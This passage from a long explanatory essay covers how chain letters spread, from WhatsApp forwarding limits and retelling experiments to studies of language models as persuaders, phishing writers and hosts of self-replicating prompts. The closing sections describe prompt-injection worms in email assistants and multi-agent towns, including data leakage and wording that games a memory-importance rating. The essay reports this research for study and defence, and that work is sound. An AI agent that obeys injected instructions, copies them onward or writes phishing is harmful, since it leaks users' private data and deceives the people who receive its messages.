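A platform can also make a text harder to pass on. WhatsApp began doing this in July 2018, after false rumors about child kidnappers had led to killings in India. It limited users in India to forwarding a message to five chats at once and set the limit elsewhere at 20. In January 2019 it extended the limit of five to everyone. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through a chain of at least five forwards.

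WhatsApp said its earlier limits had reduced forwarding by 25 percent worldwide, and the 2020 rule reduced the number of highly forwarded messages by 70 percent within weeks. Outsiders can't easily check these figures because private chats are encrypted. The figures also count forwards, not how many people saw or believed a message. When someone copies a text and pastes it into a new message, that message starts without a history of forwards, so highly forwarded messages could have fallen more than highly copied texts.

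*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) used data from WhatsApp in Brazil, India and Indonesia to model the five-chat limit on forwarding. It adapted an epidemic model, in which people have either not seen a message, received it, or begun to spread it. In the model, limits on forwarding delayed the spread of messages considerably but didn't stop highly viral content from getting through public groups.

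A simple example shows why. Suppose one reader in 50 forwards a message to 20 groups, each with 100 new readers. R is then

20 × 100 ÷ 50 = 40

With a limit of five groups, R falls to 10. If every copy reaches someone new, the message still reaches a million people, but in six rounds instead of four. If only one reader in 1,000 forwards the message, the same limit reduces R from 2 to 0.5 and the message dies out. The limit therefore stops texts that few people want to forward and only slows the most popular ones. A delay can still be useful if it gives fact-checkers time to respond.

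The limit also applies to each act of forwarding, so a user can send a message to five chats and then to five more. The reach of a single forward depends on the size of the groups. In 2019 a WhatsApp group could have 256 members, so forwarding to five full groups reached up to 1,275 other people. In 2022 WhatsApp announced that users could send an already forwarded message to only one group at a time, but it also raised the maximum group size to 1,024. A single forward could then reach up to 1,023 others, although few groups are that large.

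## Which content survives retelling by people and by language models, 2001 to 2026

Facebook's records showed that texts with certain phrases were copied more, but not that the phrases caused the copying. Researchers can test for causation by randomly assigning people slightly different versions of a text. They have mostly done this with stories, so the results are more relevant to the testimonials and warnings in chain letters than to the requests for copies.

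### Disgusting urban legends

*Emotional Selection in Memes* (Heath, Bell and Sternberg, 2001) tested whether people pass on stories for the emotions they cause as well as for the information in them. The study used urban legends, which people tell as true, and focused on disgust because people seemed unlikely to want to share it.

In the first study, 63 students at Duke University rated 112 legends on seven-point scales. At least 76 of the legends contained something known to cause disgust, such as a person eating part of a rat. After the researchers adjusted for plausibility and other informational qualities, students were more willing to pass on stories that disgusted them. The coefficient was 0.27 for disgust, 0.49 for interest and 0.34 for plausibility. Practical information and moral lessons made no clear difference. Disgust had no clear effect before the adjustment, so this study alone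 is fairly weak evidence that it helps stories spread.

For the second study, an experiment, Heath and colleagues picked 12 of the disgusting legends at random and produced three increasingly disgusting versions of each. In the mildest version of one story, a man smells something odd in his soda and finds a dead rat before drinking any. In the next he drinks the soda, and in the strongest he also swallows pieces of the rat. Each of 42 students read all 12 stories at one level of disgust.

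Students were 0.71 points more willing, on a seven-point scale, to pass on the strongest versions than the mildest, even though they found the strongest least plausible. The middle versions scored only 0.07 points higher than the mildest, which could easily be chance. The strongest versions also made students angrier and sadder, but the difference in willingness remained after the researchers adjusted for other emotions.

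The first two studies relied on what students said they would do. For the third, the researchers counted how many of ten websites about urban legends included each of the 76 disgusting stories. Each additional disgusting element raised a story's chance of appearing on another site by about 20 percent. This measure is closer to real-world success, but the people who ran the sites chose which stories to include and may have liked disgusting ones.

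Nichols (2002) argues in *On the genealogy of norms* that sixteenth-century rules of etiquette against disgusting acts were much more likely to survive than other rules of the time. But some of those rules may have lasted because they were useful, an advantage that a story about a rat in a soda does not have.

### Choosing, remembering and passing on

A story can succeed because people choose to hear it, remember it or choose to tell it to someone else. Eriksson and Coultas separated these three phases in experiments published in 2014. *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (Stubbersfield, 2022) reviews their results and related research.

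Eriksson and Coultas used urban legends to test three phases of transmission. In the first, people chose which legends to read based on their headlines. The second used a transmission chain, a method the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced in 1932, in which each person reads the previous person's version of a story and retells it from memory. In the third, people chose which stories to pass on. More disgusting stories did better in all three phases.

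Disgusting stories didn't have this advantage everywhere. A follow-up study, *Cross-cultural differences in emotional selection on transmission of information* (Eriksson, Coultas and de Barra, 2016), compared Americans with Indians. Americans again preferred to share disgusting stories, but Indians preferred to share stories that made them feel happy or surprised. Indians also recalled disgusting stories no better than others. Stubbersfield's review concludes that the evidence for people choosing to pass on disgusting stories is best for Americans.

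The distinction between remembering and passing on matters for chain letters because people can photocopy a letter without remembering it. *From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) compared the two directly. Acerbi wrote three short stories, each with an ordinary version and one with a negative, threatening or disgusting detail. In the first experiment, 1,080 people in Britain retold the stories in chains of three, with 60 chains for each version. In the second, 1,200 others read the original stories and said whether they would share them, either anonymously on a large site such as Reddit or with friends on social media.

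| Added detail | Retelling | Odds of sharing anonymously | Odds of sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | More of the story survived | 1.9 times as high | 1.8 times as high |
| Threatening | More of the story survived | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Disgusting | No clear difference | 0.7 times as high | No clear difference |

If 20 percent of people would share the ordinary version of a story, about 32 percent would share the negative one, since the odds of sharing it are 1.9 times as high. The threatening detail helped people retell a story but didn't make them more willing to share it, so results from retelling don't necessarily apply to a forwarded email or a pasted status.

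Acerbi expected disgust to help and was surprised that it didn't. But his test of disgust was rather weak, because both versions of the story were about a disease outbreak in a hospital and only one mentioned feces. He also used only one story for each kind of detail, so it is hard to know how much the results depended on the story.

People said they would share with friends 18 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent when sharing anonymously. Acerbi suggests that they may have been worried about their reputation. Luck letters often went out without the sender's name, which would have removed this worry, but the recipient then had no friend's judgment to rely on.

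### Threats and strong feelings

Blaine and Boyer's 2018 experiment seems to contradict Acerbi's result for threats. They also removed the need to remember anything, by letting people choose which items to pass to another person. Stubbersfield reports that people chose threatening items more often than positive, neutral or other negative ones.

The difference may lie in the warning's purpose. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) describe the material, which they later gave to a chatbot, in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. It included a report on a brand of running shoe that a friend wanted to buy, with a warning that the shoe's strap could cause sprained ankles. That warning was useful to the person receiving it, whereas a threatening detail in a news story may be of no use to the reader's friends.

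If this explanation is right, Blaine and Boyer's result applies better to virus hoaxes than to luck letters. A virus hoax warns of a danger that supposedly already exists, so passing it on seems to protect a friend, whereas a luck letter threatens readers who don't send copies, so passing it on exposes a friend to the same threat.

What people pass on also depends on their audience. Stubbersfield reports that Fay and colleagues found in 2021 that people favored negative information when the recipient was absent but not when the recipient was present, probably because they wanted to make a good impression. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found in 2018 that people preferred to share positive stories with strangers and negative ones only with friends. In their experiment, threatening information did worse than positive information.

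Alternatively, the strength of an emotion may matter more than whether it is pleasant. Berger and Milkman found in 2012 that people were more likely to share surprising news articles, and Acerbi cites their work as evidence that emotional content spreads online whether it is positive or negative. Stubbersfield thinks arousal, or how stirred up people feel, may explain why surprising articles were shared more.

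Stubbersfield and two colleagues had 120 people retell urban legends in chains of three. People recalled the legends that caused strong emotions more accurately, whether those legends were positive or negative. Van Leeuwen's experiment tested only the choice to pass something on, and it gave limited support to the idea that people favor emotional content when making that choice. The evidence that emotional arousal helps people remember a story is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads them to share it.

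Chain letters and hoaxes also borrowed authority from bishops, officers and government agencies. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues, 2021), people heard a creation story in either a high-prestige or a low-prestige regional accent. The accent affected what they passed on, but less than several kinds of content did, including social and negative information. However, an accent is only a rough stand-in for a named authority, and the experiment tested how well people reproduced a story rather than whether they obeyed a request in it.

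### What the experiments left out

None of these experiments varied a deadline, a copy quota or a promise of good luck. Heath and colleagues mention an email that promised readers $1,000 from Bill Gates if it reached 1,000 people, but only to show that a successful message can be cheerful. The stories in their experiments didn't ask anyone to send copies.

The evidence that these three features helped letters spread still comes from the histories of the letters. Testing them on a small scale would be simple. Researchers could send people different versions of a harmless letter, with or without a deadline, and count the copies that came back to an address they controlled. This would measure compliance and distribution directly, instead of asking people to predict their own behavior.

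Such a test would need many participants. Suppose the deadline raises compliance from 5 percent to 6 percent, which is enough for one letter to replace another under VanArsdale's one-in-a-hundred rule. With 1,000 people in each group, about 50 would comply in one and 60 in the other, a difference that chance alone would often produce. Researchers would need roughly 8,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. The experiments on stories had between a few dozen and about a thousand participants, so they could have missed effects of the size that mattered in the 1979 capture.

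### Sperber's objection

The anthropologist Dan Sperber has a more basic objection to treating ideas as things that replicate. When we hear a story, we work out what the speaker meant, fill the gaps with what we already know and later tell our own version, rather than storing the speaker's words. Two versions may therefore share details because the speakers think alike, even if neither got those details from the other.

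In one story used in transmission chains, a man takes an old woman's bag, and it is unclear whether he is helping her or robbing her. Bebbington and colleagues found in 2017 that people retelling the story tended to turn such ambiguous details into something bad. Different people could independently make the man a thief, so a story about a thief could become common without any of them having heard one.

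Sperber's alternative is cultural attraction theory. Changes to a story tend to favor some directions, so versions that started out different can converge on a similar form, called an attractor. On this view, a folk tale may stay recognizable for centuries because each generation rebuilds it in much the same way, even if nobody copies it accurately.

The changes at each step can be small. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes an experiment in which adults learned a small artificial language in chains, each from what the previous participant had produced. The first version varied unpredictably, and this variation gradually disappeared along the chains, although each learner had only a weak tendency to remove it.

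A calculation shows how weak tendencies add up. Suppose a dull detail has a 70 percent chance of surviving each retelling and a frightening one has an 80 percent chance. After ten retellings, the chances are

- dull detail: 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3 percent
- frightening detail: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 percent

The frightening detail is only slightly more likely to survive one retelling, but almost four times as likely to survive ten.

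Sperber's objection is strong for stories that people retell from memory. If most details change at every step, an improvement in one version is soon lost, so selection between versions can't accumulate many improvements. The objection is much weaker for photocopied letters. The claim that the general's wife died after 51 days appeared in letters because people photocopied pages that contained it, not because anyone had a natural tendency to make it. On Facebook, 89 percent of pasted statuses were exact copies, so most of the wording also came directly from an earlier text.

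Retyped letters fall between the two. A typist copied most of the words but repaired those that made no sense, for instance by changing "his death" to "her death" in a letter where the general had lost his wife. Attraction may also partly explain why the plots of testimonials outlasted the names.

The objection also concerns only how a text changes. Even a perfect photocopy spreads no further unless a reader understands it and decides to send it on.

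### Five stories retold by ChatGPT

Acerbi and Stubbersfield used the same method with a language model. They took material from five experiments with people and asked the January 9, 2023 version of ChatGPT to summarize it, making the story shorter and leaving out information if necessary. They then gave ChatGPT its own summary with the same instruction, and repeated this once more. Each experiment had five of these three-step chains, though the procedure for the shoe report was slightly different.

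In every experiment, ChatGPT favored the kind of content people had favored. The table shows the difference in the share of information it retained.

| Favored content | Compared with | Difference in share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Threats from a product | Other statements about the product | 52 percentage points |
| Social information, such as an affair | Non-social information, such as the weather | 32 points |
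| Negative events | Positive events | 12 points |
| Negative, social or biologically impossible events | Other parts of a creation story | 8 points |
| Behavior that fits gender stereotypes | Behavior that doesn't | 6 points |

ChatGPT also tended to turn ambiguous details into negative ones, such as the man with the old woman's bag.

The researchers think ChatGPT acquired these preferences from its training text, which came from people who had them. That is plausible, but they didn't compare models trained on different texts. The mechanism must differ from a person's in at least one way. People forget parts of a story, while ChatGPT had the complete text each time it wrote a summary and dropped information because it was instructed to write something shorter.

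People at the start of a chain of retellings had remembered more of what went against gender stereotypes, and the stereotypes gained the advantage only later, but ChatGPT favored the stereotypes from the first summary. It also retained gossip better than other social information, whereas people had retained both equally well.

Most of the change happened in the first summary, and the next two were fairly similar to it. One summary was therefore enough to show which content ChatGPT tended to keep, and the 15 summaries in each experiment are much less informative than 15 independent tests. The five chains started from the same text and gave similar results, so they are better evidence of how ChatGPT treated those particular stories than of how it would treat others.

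### Fifty rounds of the telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran much longer chains, of 50 steps each. They used six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3, and 20 texts written by people. They told the model either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. They then gave the output to a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction. They ran five chains for each combination of model, text and instruction, which made 1,800 chains and 90,000 texts.

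The researchers measured four properties automatically: toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. To look for an attractor, they fitted a straight line to the relation between the value at the start of a chain and the value at the end:

final value = *a* + *s* × initial value

Suppose the property is length, *a* is 300 characters and *s* is 0.4. A text of 1,000 characters then has about 700 after one chain of 50 steps. If that text starts another chain, it ends with about 580 characters. The attractor is the length that no longer changes,

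*a* ÷ (1 − *s*) = 300 ÷ 0.6 = 500 characters

Its strength is 1 − *s*, here 0.6. A strength of 1 means that the initial length does not affect the expected final length, and a strength of 0 means that there is no pull.

Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. Changes in the other properties depended more on the model. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model, but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. Freer instructions also led to stronger attraction, which was greatest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Rephrasing left the range of positivity mostly unchanged.

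Results after one step were often a poor guide to results after 50. When models took inspiration from a text, Mistral's output was less toxic than that of the smaller Llama model after the first step, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic. Acerbi and Stubbersfield had found little change after the first step, but they used chains of only three steps and repeated the same instruction to summarize, which leaves a model less freedom than asking for a new text.

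Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property, but their formula gives one whenever *s* is between −1 and 1. If the lengths after 50 steps were completely random and unrelated to the original texts, the best-fitting line would be flat, *s* would be 0 and the attractor would have the maximum strength of 1, even though the texts had not converged on any particular length. The formula measures how far a chain loses the influence of its starting point, not whether the texts have become alike.

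The texts clearly became alike in toxicity, since nearly all the values ended close to zero. For positivity, the two Llama models ended with two clusters, one positive and one negative, so a single average could fall between them, where there are few texts. The researchers also used the first 10 steps to predict the results after 50. The predictions looked reasonable, but they don't solve the problem of averaging across two clusters.

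They tested fine-tuning, the additional training that makes a model follow instructions and behave acceptably, by comparing two models with versions that hadn't had it. Fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the attraction towards low toxicity, and it led to shorter texts that were more difficult to read. The stable forms therefore depend on a company's training decisions as well as on what people have written.

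The low toxicity is compatible with ChatGPT's preference for threats and bad news, because a polite sentence can report a death. A model rewriting a luck letter might remove the insults to people who break the chain but keep the story of the man who died after throwing the letter away. All the models in both experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may have different attractors.

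### Whether a request for copies would survive

Neither experiment measured whether a request to copy the text survived, but the results give some reason to expect that this would depend on the instruction to the model. A model told to rephrase a letter without changing its meaning should usually keep the request, since it is part of that meaning. A model told to summarize the letter might leave the request out, particularly if it treated the testimonials as the main content. The warning about breaking the chain might survive better than the number of copies, because ChatGPT strongly favored threats.

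A summary could also turn the request into a description of it. For example, it could change "Send this to nine people" to "The letter asks readers to send it to nine people," which no longer asks the summary's reader to do anything. A check for the number nine alone would still count the request as preserved.

Even a fairly reliable paraphrase could stop a letter from spreading. Suppose a letter has an R of 1.2, and a model rewrites every copy before the next person reads it. If the request survives in 80 percent of the rewritten copies and the others lead to no further copies, then

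R = 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96

and the letter dies out. The request would have to survive in at least five of every six copies for circulation to hold steady. This assumes that the rewritten letters are as persuasive as the originals, and a model might make them better or worse.

Collecting letters already in circulation wouldn't show how often models drop the request to pass them on. Most letters that had lost the request would be missing from the collection, as with Bennett and colleagues' photocopied letters.

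An experiment could avoid this by passing on every version, whether or not it still had the request. Researchers could start with the Birmingham letter and run it through the three instructions that Perez and colleagues used, with summarizing as a fourth. At each step they would record separately whether the text

- asked the reader directly to make copies
- gave the right quota and deadline
- kept the promise and the threat.

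Researchers would also need a comparison letter that asks for something else, such as watering someone's plants for nine days. If models dropped both requests equally often, they would be bad at preserving requests in general. If they mainly dropped the request for copies, the cause would be specific to chain letters, perhaps training that discourages spam.

In a second test, researchers would remove the request for copies from luck letters, then ask a model to write something inspired by them. The model's training data probably includes many complete chain letters, so it might add the missing request itself. If it did, the request would be part of the attractor, the form that retellings tend toward, and a letter that had lost its request could start spreading again. A photocopier can't restore a missing request, and a person retyping the letter could do so only if they knew what chain letters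 usually contain.

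## Language models as writers of persuasive messages, 2024 to 2026

The writer of a luck letter knew nothing about most of its readers, so the 1974 letter included testimonials for several situations. A language model with some information about a recipient could pick the right story, name an authority the recipient trusts and set a believable deadline, all of which affect compliance. Email had already made copying and distribution almost effortless, so a model could help most by increasing compliance, as long as people rather than other models read and forward the messages.

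Nobody seems to have tested a chain letter written by a language model. The closest experiments measured whether people clicked on a link, gave money, signed a petition or changed their opinions after reading what a model had written.

### Clicks on phishing emails

A phishing email is meant to trick its reader into clicking a link or giving away a password. Researchers can send imitations with harmless links and count the clicks.

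In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails by GPT-4 drew more clicks than the control emails but far fewer than emails people wrote using a method based on psychological weaknesses. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested a program that looked up each person online and wrote the email without human help. Its emails did as well as those by human experts, but the experiment had only 101 participants for four kinds of email. With about 25 people in each group, the true click rates for the program and the experts could easily differ by 20 percentage points.

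In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much bigger trial on 7,741 staff of a German university. They searched the web for each person's email address. Small language models then summarized the results, chose a suitable invented sender and wrote an email, often an invitation to a conference or a collaboration. The researchers sent these emails to 3,310 people. Most of the others got either a generic password notice adapted from earlier training or a generic survey invitation written by GPT-4o. A researcher wrote to another 100 people, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing the email.

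| Participants | Control or generic emails | Emails by people | Emails by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 (2023) | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% |
| 101 (2024) | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| 7,741 (2026) | 3.7–4.1% | 24.2% | 10.0% |

In the last row, the emails in the two right-hand columns were personalized. The model's emails got almost three times as many clicks as the generic ones, but this exaggerates the effect of personalization. Only staff with information about them on the web could get a personalized email, and they also clicked more often on generic ones. Among these staff, about 6.8 percent clicked on the survey invitation and about 4.9 percent on the password notice, so the personalized emails were clicked between 1.5 and 2 times as often. These figures are rough, because only about 300 such people received each generic email.

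The emails also used different stories, and the story can matter as much as personal details. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, describes an experiment in which Goel, Williams and Dincelli sent eight kinds of email to 7,225 students. A threat about course registration worked on 37.3 percent of the students who received it, compared with 13.3 percent across all eight kinds.

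Czybik and colleagues think their click rates are a lower bound, because they had warned the staff beforehand and used models much weaker than the best available. The model's main advantage was its low cost. Its emails cost 3 cents each, or about 30 cents per click, while the researcher needed almost half an hour of work per click.

According to SecurityWeek, the security training company Hoxhunt reported that its model-written phishing emails were 31 percent less effective than those of human experts in 2023 but 24 percent more effective by March 2025. The click rates in Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) make this less impressive. In March 2025, they were 2.78 percent for the model and 2.25 percent for the human experts. The experts' rate in 2023 was 4.2 percent, so the model's rate then must have been about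 2.9 percent. The model's emails had not become more successful, but recipients had become better at spotting the human-written ones, perhaps because they had all trained on Hoxhunt's platform.

### Appeals written for one reader

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested something closer to a chain letter, a single post of up to 280 characters asking for a donation to a cancer charity. Each participant read six posts and could keep a real ten-cent bonus or give some of it to the charities. In the first experiment, with 658 people, the average post by GPT-4.5 received 14.2 percent of the bonus, compared with 12.7 percent for posts by people trained in behavioral science. In the second, with 642 people, the model's posts averaged 13.3 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for posts by ordinary people competing for a $10 prize. These differences are probably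 real, but they amount to less than a third of a cent per post.

Some of the posts were meant for readers of a particular age, sex, political view and degree of religious belief. In the first experiment, these posts raised no more money than generic ones, even when they reached the right readers. In the second, they raised slightly more, 13.7 percent of the bonus compared with 11.1 percent for generic posts. In both experiments, targeted posts raised less when they reached the wrong kind of reader.

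More information about the reader doesn't necessarily help either. In the university trial, the personalized emails got more than 12 percent from staff with short or medium profiles but only about 6 percent from those with the longest, hardly more than the generic emails got from the same group. Czybik and colleagues found that the model used fewer of the specific facts when it had a long profile.

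When the first reader of a personalized chain letter forwards it, the next reader gets details chosen for someone else. Personalization could therefore raise compliance in the first round and lower it in the second, unless each sender has a model rewrite the letter for the next reader.

### Conversations with champion debaters

Models have had their best results in live conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who chatted by text with a model or a person without knowing which. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale before and after the chat. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

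In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the model raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The models' advantage in changing opinions depended on writing a lot very quickly. They answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models no longer outperformed the debaters, who had since had eight hours of coaching. A luck letter is short and can't answer objections, so it would lose much of this advantage. But the restricted models still matched coached champions, who are more persuasive than most people who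 rewrite chain letters.

The models' effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. Fading would matter less for a chain letter with a twenty-four-hour deadline, because the reader has to comply only once.

A more serious limit is that the people in these conversations were all strangers. Chain letters and hoaxes usually come from friends, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the models may not be more persuasive than people the reader knows and trusts.

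### From agreeing to forwarding

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people to sign real petitions, which meant entering their names and email addresses on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

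The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. A modest link between opinions and signatures would be hard to detect with only eight strategies and such small differences between them. Still, the result is a good reason not to predict people's actions from their stated opinions.

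For the same reason, we can't infer from clicks or signatures how many people would forward a message. Signing a petition commits only the signer, but forwarding it also risks annoying friends. A model could double the number of people who click on a message without changing its R, if none of them forwards it.

None of the experiments described so far counted forwarded messages, and the closest studies asked only whether people intended to share them. Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, showed 988 Americans 20 false statements about COVID-19, half of them written by GPT-4. People found GPT-4's statements less accurate but were equally willing to share both kinds, at about 12 percent. This result is better for GPT-4 than it seems, because the human statements came from fact-checking websites and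 an earlier study, so many had presumably already spread, whereas GPT-4 was only asked, in one sentence, to write something incorrect.

In *Designed to Spread* (2025), Qian, Lei and colleagues trained a system to rewrite posts so that more people would share them, for example by making them more emotional or more useful. They showed 100 users of X pairs of original and rewritten posts, and the users chose the rewritten text 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. But the users had to choose one even if they would have shared neither, so the result doesn't show that rewriting would produce more copies. *Amplifying Your Social Media Presence* (2025) also had models write posts for people to repost, but estimated their spread by simulation.

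*Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) found that people were less willing to share posts they thought a machine had made, although their willingness to share some of these posts was still high. When a friend forwards such a message, the recipient may not realize that a machine made it.

### Rewording every copy

Many people worry more about how easily models can vary a text than about how persuasive models are. The argument is that people, filters and web searches recognize a hoax because many people receive the same wording. If a model can easily reword every copy, all three should catch fewer of them.

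Several defenses, such as filters for "ILOVEYOU" and web searches for the name of the teddy bear file, depended on messages sharing the same wording. Researchers who test employees with fake phishing messages also worry about people comparing them. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) split employees into 30 groups, partly to make it harder for colleagues to warn each other.

However, people can recognize a type of message even when the wording is new to them. The German university's password notice got 4.1 percent, down from 5.3 and 7.0 percent for similar emails in 2024. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff were learning to spot such emails, though holidays and unused accounts could also explain the drop. Someone who is tired of luck letters may likewise throw away a new one, however it is worded.

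The claim about cost is correct. In the university trial, the model took about ten seconds to write each email on hardware that rents for about $2 an hour, so each email cost roughly half a cent. But that covers only the emails the model writes. When a person forwards an email in the usual way, their friends all get the same text.

Even so, rewording only the first copies would make each version rare for some time. Suppose someone sends out 1,000 differently worded letters with an R of 1.2. After 20 rounds there are

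1,000 × 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38,000 letters

in circulation, but only about 38 with each wording. Someone who searched for a sentence from one of them would probably find nothing. If one version became common, it would be as easy to look up as any other hoax. Some details, such as that file name, also can't vary. None of these studies tested how well web searches work against reworded messages.

*Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) tested Gmail's filter on 600 phishing emails from an existing collection. The filter missed 11 in their original wording, 41 after one kind of rewording and 117 after another. With the second rewording, it still stopped four out of five, but more than ten times as many got through as with the original wording. If a message would have an R of 5 with no filter, the original wording would give it an R of 5 × 11 ÷ 600 ≈ 0.09, and the most successful rewording 5 × 117 ÷ 600 ≈ 0.98.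 However, the filter may have done unusually well on the originals because it could have processed them before.

Filters can also adapt. *MultiPhishGuard* (2025) describes a detector that trains on reworded phishing emails. Filters can check more than the text. The German university's filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails, but Czybik and colleagues point out that it could have caught them by the names of the invented senders, which the researchers had reused. A phishing email also needs a link, and rewording the text doesn't change where the link leads.

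These alternatives work less well against chain letters, because a luck letter needs no link or attachment and comes from a friend's real account. A filter could still detect behavior such as one person suddenly writing to everyone in an address book.

A chain letter also has to keep its request for copies, and readers can treat any such request as a sign of a hoax, however it is worded.

Rewording a text could also remove whatever made people copy it. A model asked only to vary the wording might drop phrases like "paste if you agree", which were associated with more copying on Facebook. But rewording needn't make a text less persuasive. Most changes to the Facebook statuses seemed to make little difference, and people in Qian and colleagues' experiment usually preferred the rewritten posts.

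If a model reworded every copy of a chain letter, a phrase that happened to persuade more people would be missing from the next copy. Selection could then act only on features that survive rewording, such as the plot of a testimonial or the number of copies to send.

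## Prompts that spread through AI agents and their users, 2024 to 2026

When a model only writes or rewords a chain letter, a person still has to send it. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as an email account. It can be a host too, because it can read a message and send copies without anyone's help.

The model behind an agent receives one long text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and any emails or web pages the agent has opened. Developers can label these parts, but the labels don't reliably stop the model from obeying an instruction it finds in an email, a problem security researchers call prompt injection. A person can tell an email that says "forward this to all your friends" from an instruction from his boss, but a model may treat both as orders.

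A self-replicating prompt is an injected instruction that causes the model to write the instruction out again. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, define it by what a model G produces:

G(w + x + y) → payload + x

Here x is the prompt, w and y are the text around it, such as the rest of an email, and the payload is anything else the attacker wants in the output, such as private information. A second model that reads the output receives the same instruction, because the output contains x. For the prompt to spread, the software around the first model must also send the output to someone or save it where another model will read it.

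The model that reads a self-replicating prompt also copies it, so the prompt, unlike ILOVEYOU, doesn't need a separate program to make copies.

### The email assistant

Cohen and colleagues named their worm Morris II after the Morris worm of 1988 because students at Cornell had written both. They built an email assistant that answers messages automatically. For each new message, it searches the stored mail for related emails and gives them to the model as background. If one of those emails contains the worm's prompt, the model may copy it into a reply to somebody else, along with phone numbers and addresses from the other emails. The reply then goes into the next person's stored mail.

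The first test ran Gemini Pro and ChatGPT 4.0 on 50 real emails from one researcher's account. The researchers varied how many stored emails the assistant retrieved and counted only exact copies of the prompt. The table gives the results for Gemini.

| Emails retrieved | Infected email among them | Gemini copies the prompt and leaks data |
|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% |
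| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% |

Retrieving more emails made it more likely that the infected one was among them, but less likely that Gemini copied the prompt. ChatGPT copied it every time with up to 10 emails, and 30 to 50 percent of the time with more than 10.

The mailbox in this test held only 50 emails, including the infected one, so a random choice of 15 would include that email 30 percent of the time, more often than the assistant retrieved it. In a mailbox of 5,000, the chance would be only 0.3 percent. A later version of the study used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), about one in five generated messages infected a new assistant in one configuration.

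*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the conference version, reports that each infected assistant infected 20 others within one to three days. An R of 20 is far higher than any luck letter's, but everyone in this simulation had the same kind of assistant. If only one correspondent in 50 had that kind, R would be 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4 over the same period.

In a January 2025 revision of their paper, Cohen and colleagues proposed a filter called the Virtual Donkey. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of harmless messages. If one message in 10,000 contained a worm, the filter would raise about 150 false alarms for each worm it caught, so a company might hesitate to let it block messages automatically.

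### Chains and towns of agents

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied agents that work together. In their first experiment, one agent read an email, PDF or web page and passed its work to others, such as a summarizer, an editor and a writer. The researchers put a malicious prompt into the document and compared a version that copied itself with one that didn't. They used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

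Copying is most useful to an attacker when the agents can't all read the original prompt. When each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, a prompt that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent. When all the agents saw the whole conversation, copying helped much less with GPT-4o, raising the success rate of scams and similar attacks by about 14 percent. In larger groups, the prompt that didn't copy itself was slightly better at stealing data, possibly because the agents had less to do.

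The attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against GPT-3.5, a weaker model that more often produced an error, did nothing or reproduced the prompt incompletely. A more capable model can spread a prompt better just by copying it more accurately. Chain letters had a similar problem when a photocopy was too faint to read.

In the second experiment, 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents talked in pairs in a simulated town, and one agent started with the prompt. The prompt reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 in the largest after about 10.7. Larger towns took fewer turns relative to their population, which Lee and Tiwari describe as more efficient spread. But any text that spreads exponentially will show this pattern, because reaching five times as many agents takes only a few more doublings.

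These agents' memory system rated the importance of each memory and retrieved only three at a time. The prompt included wording that raised its rating. Without this wording, GPT-4o rated the prompt 1.94 out of 10 instead of 10, and the prompt stopped spreading after about three turns.

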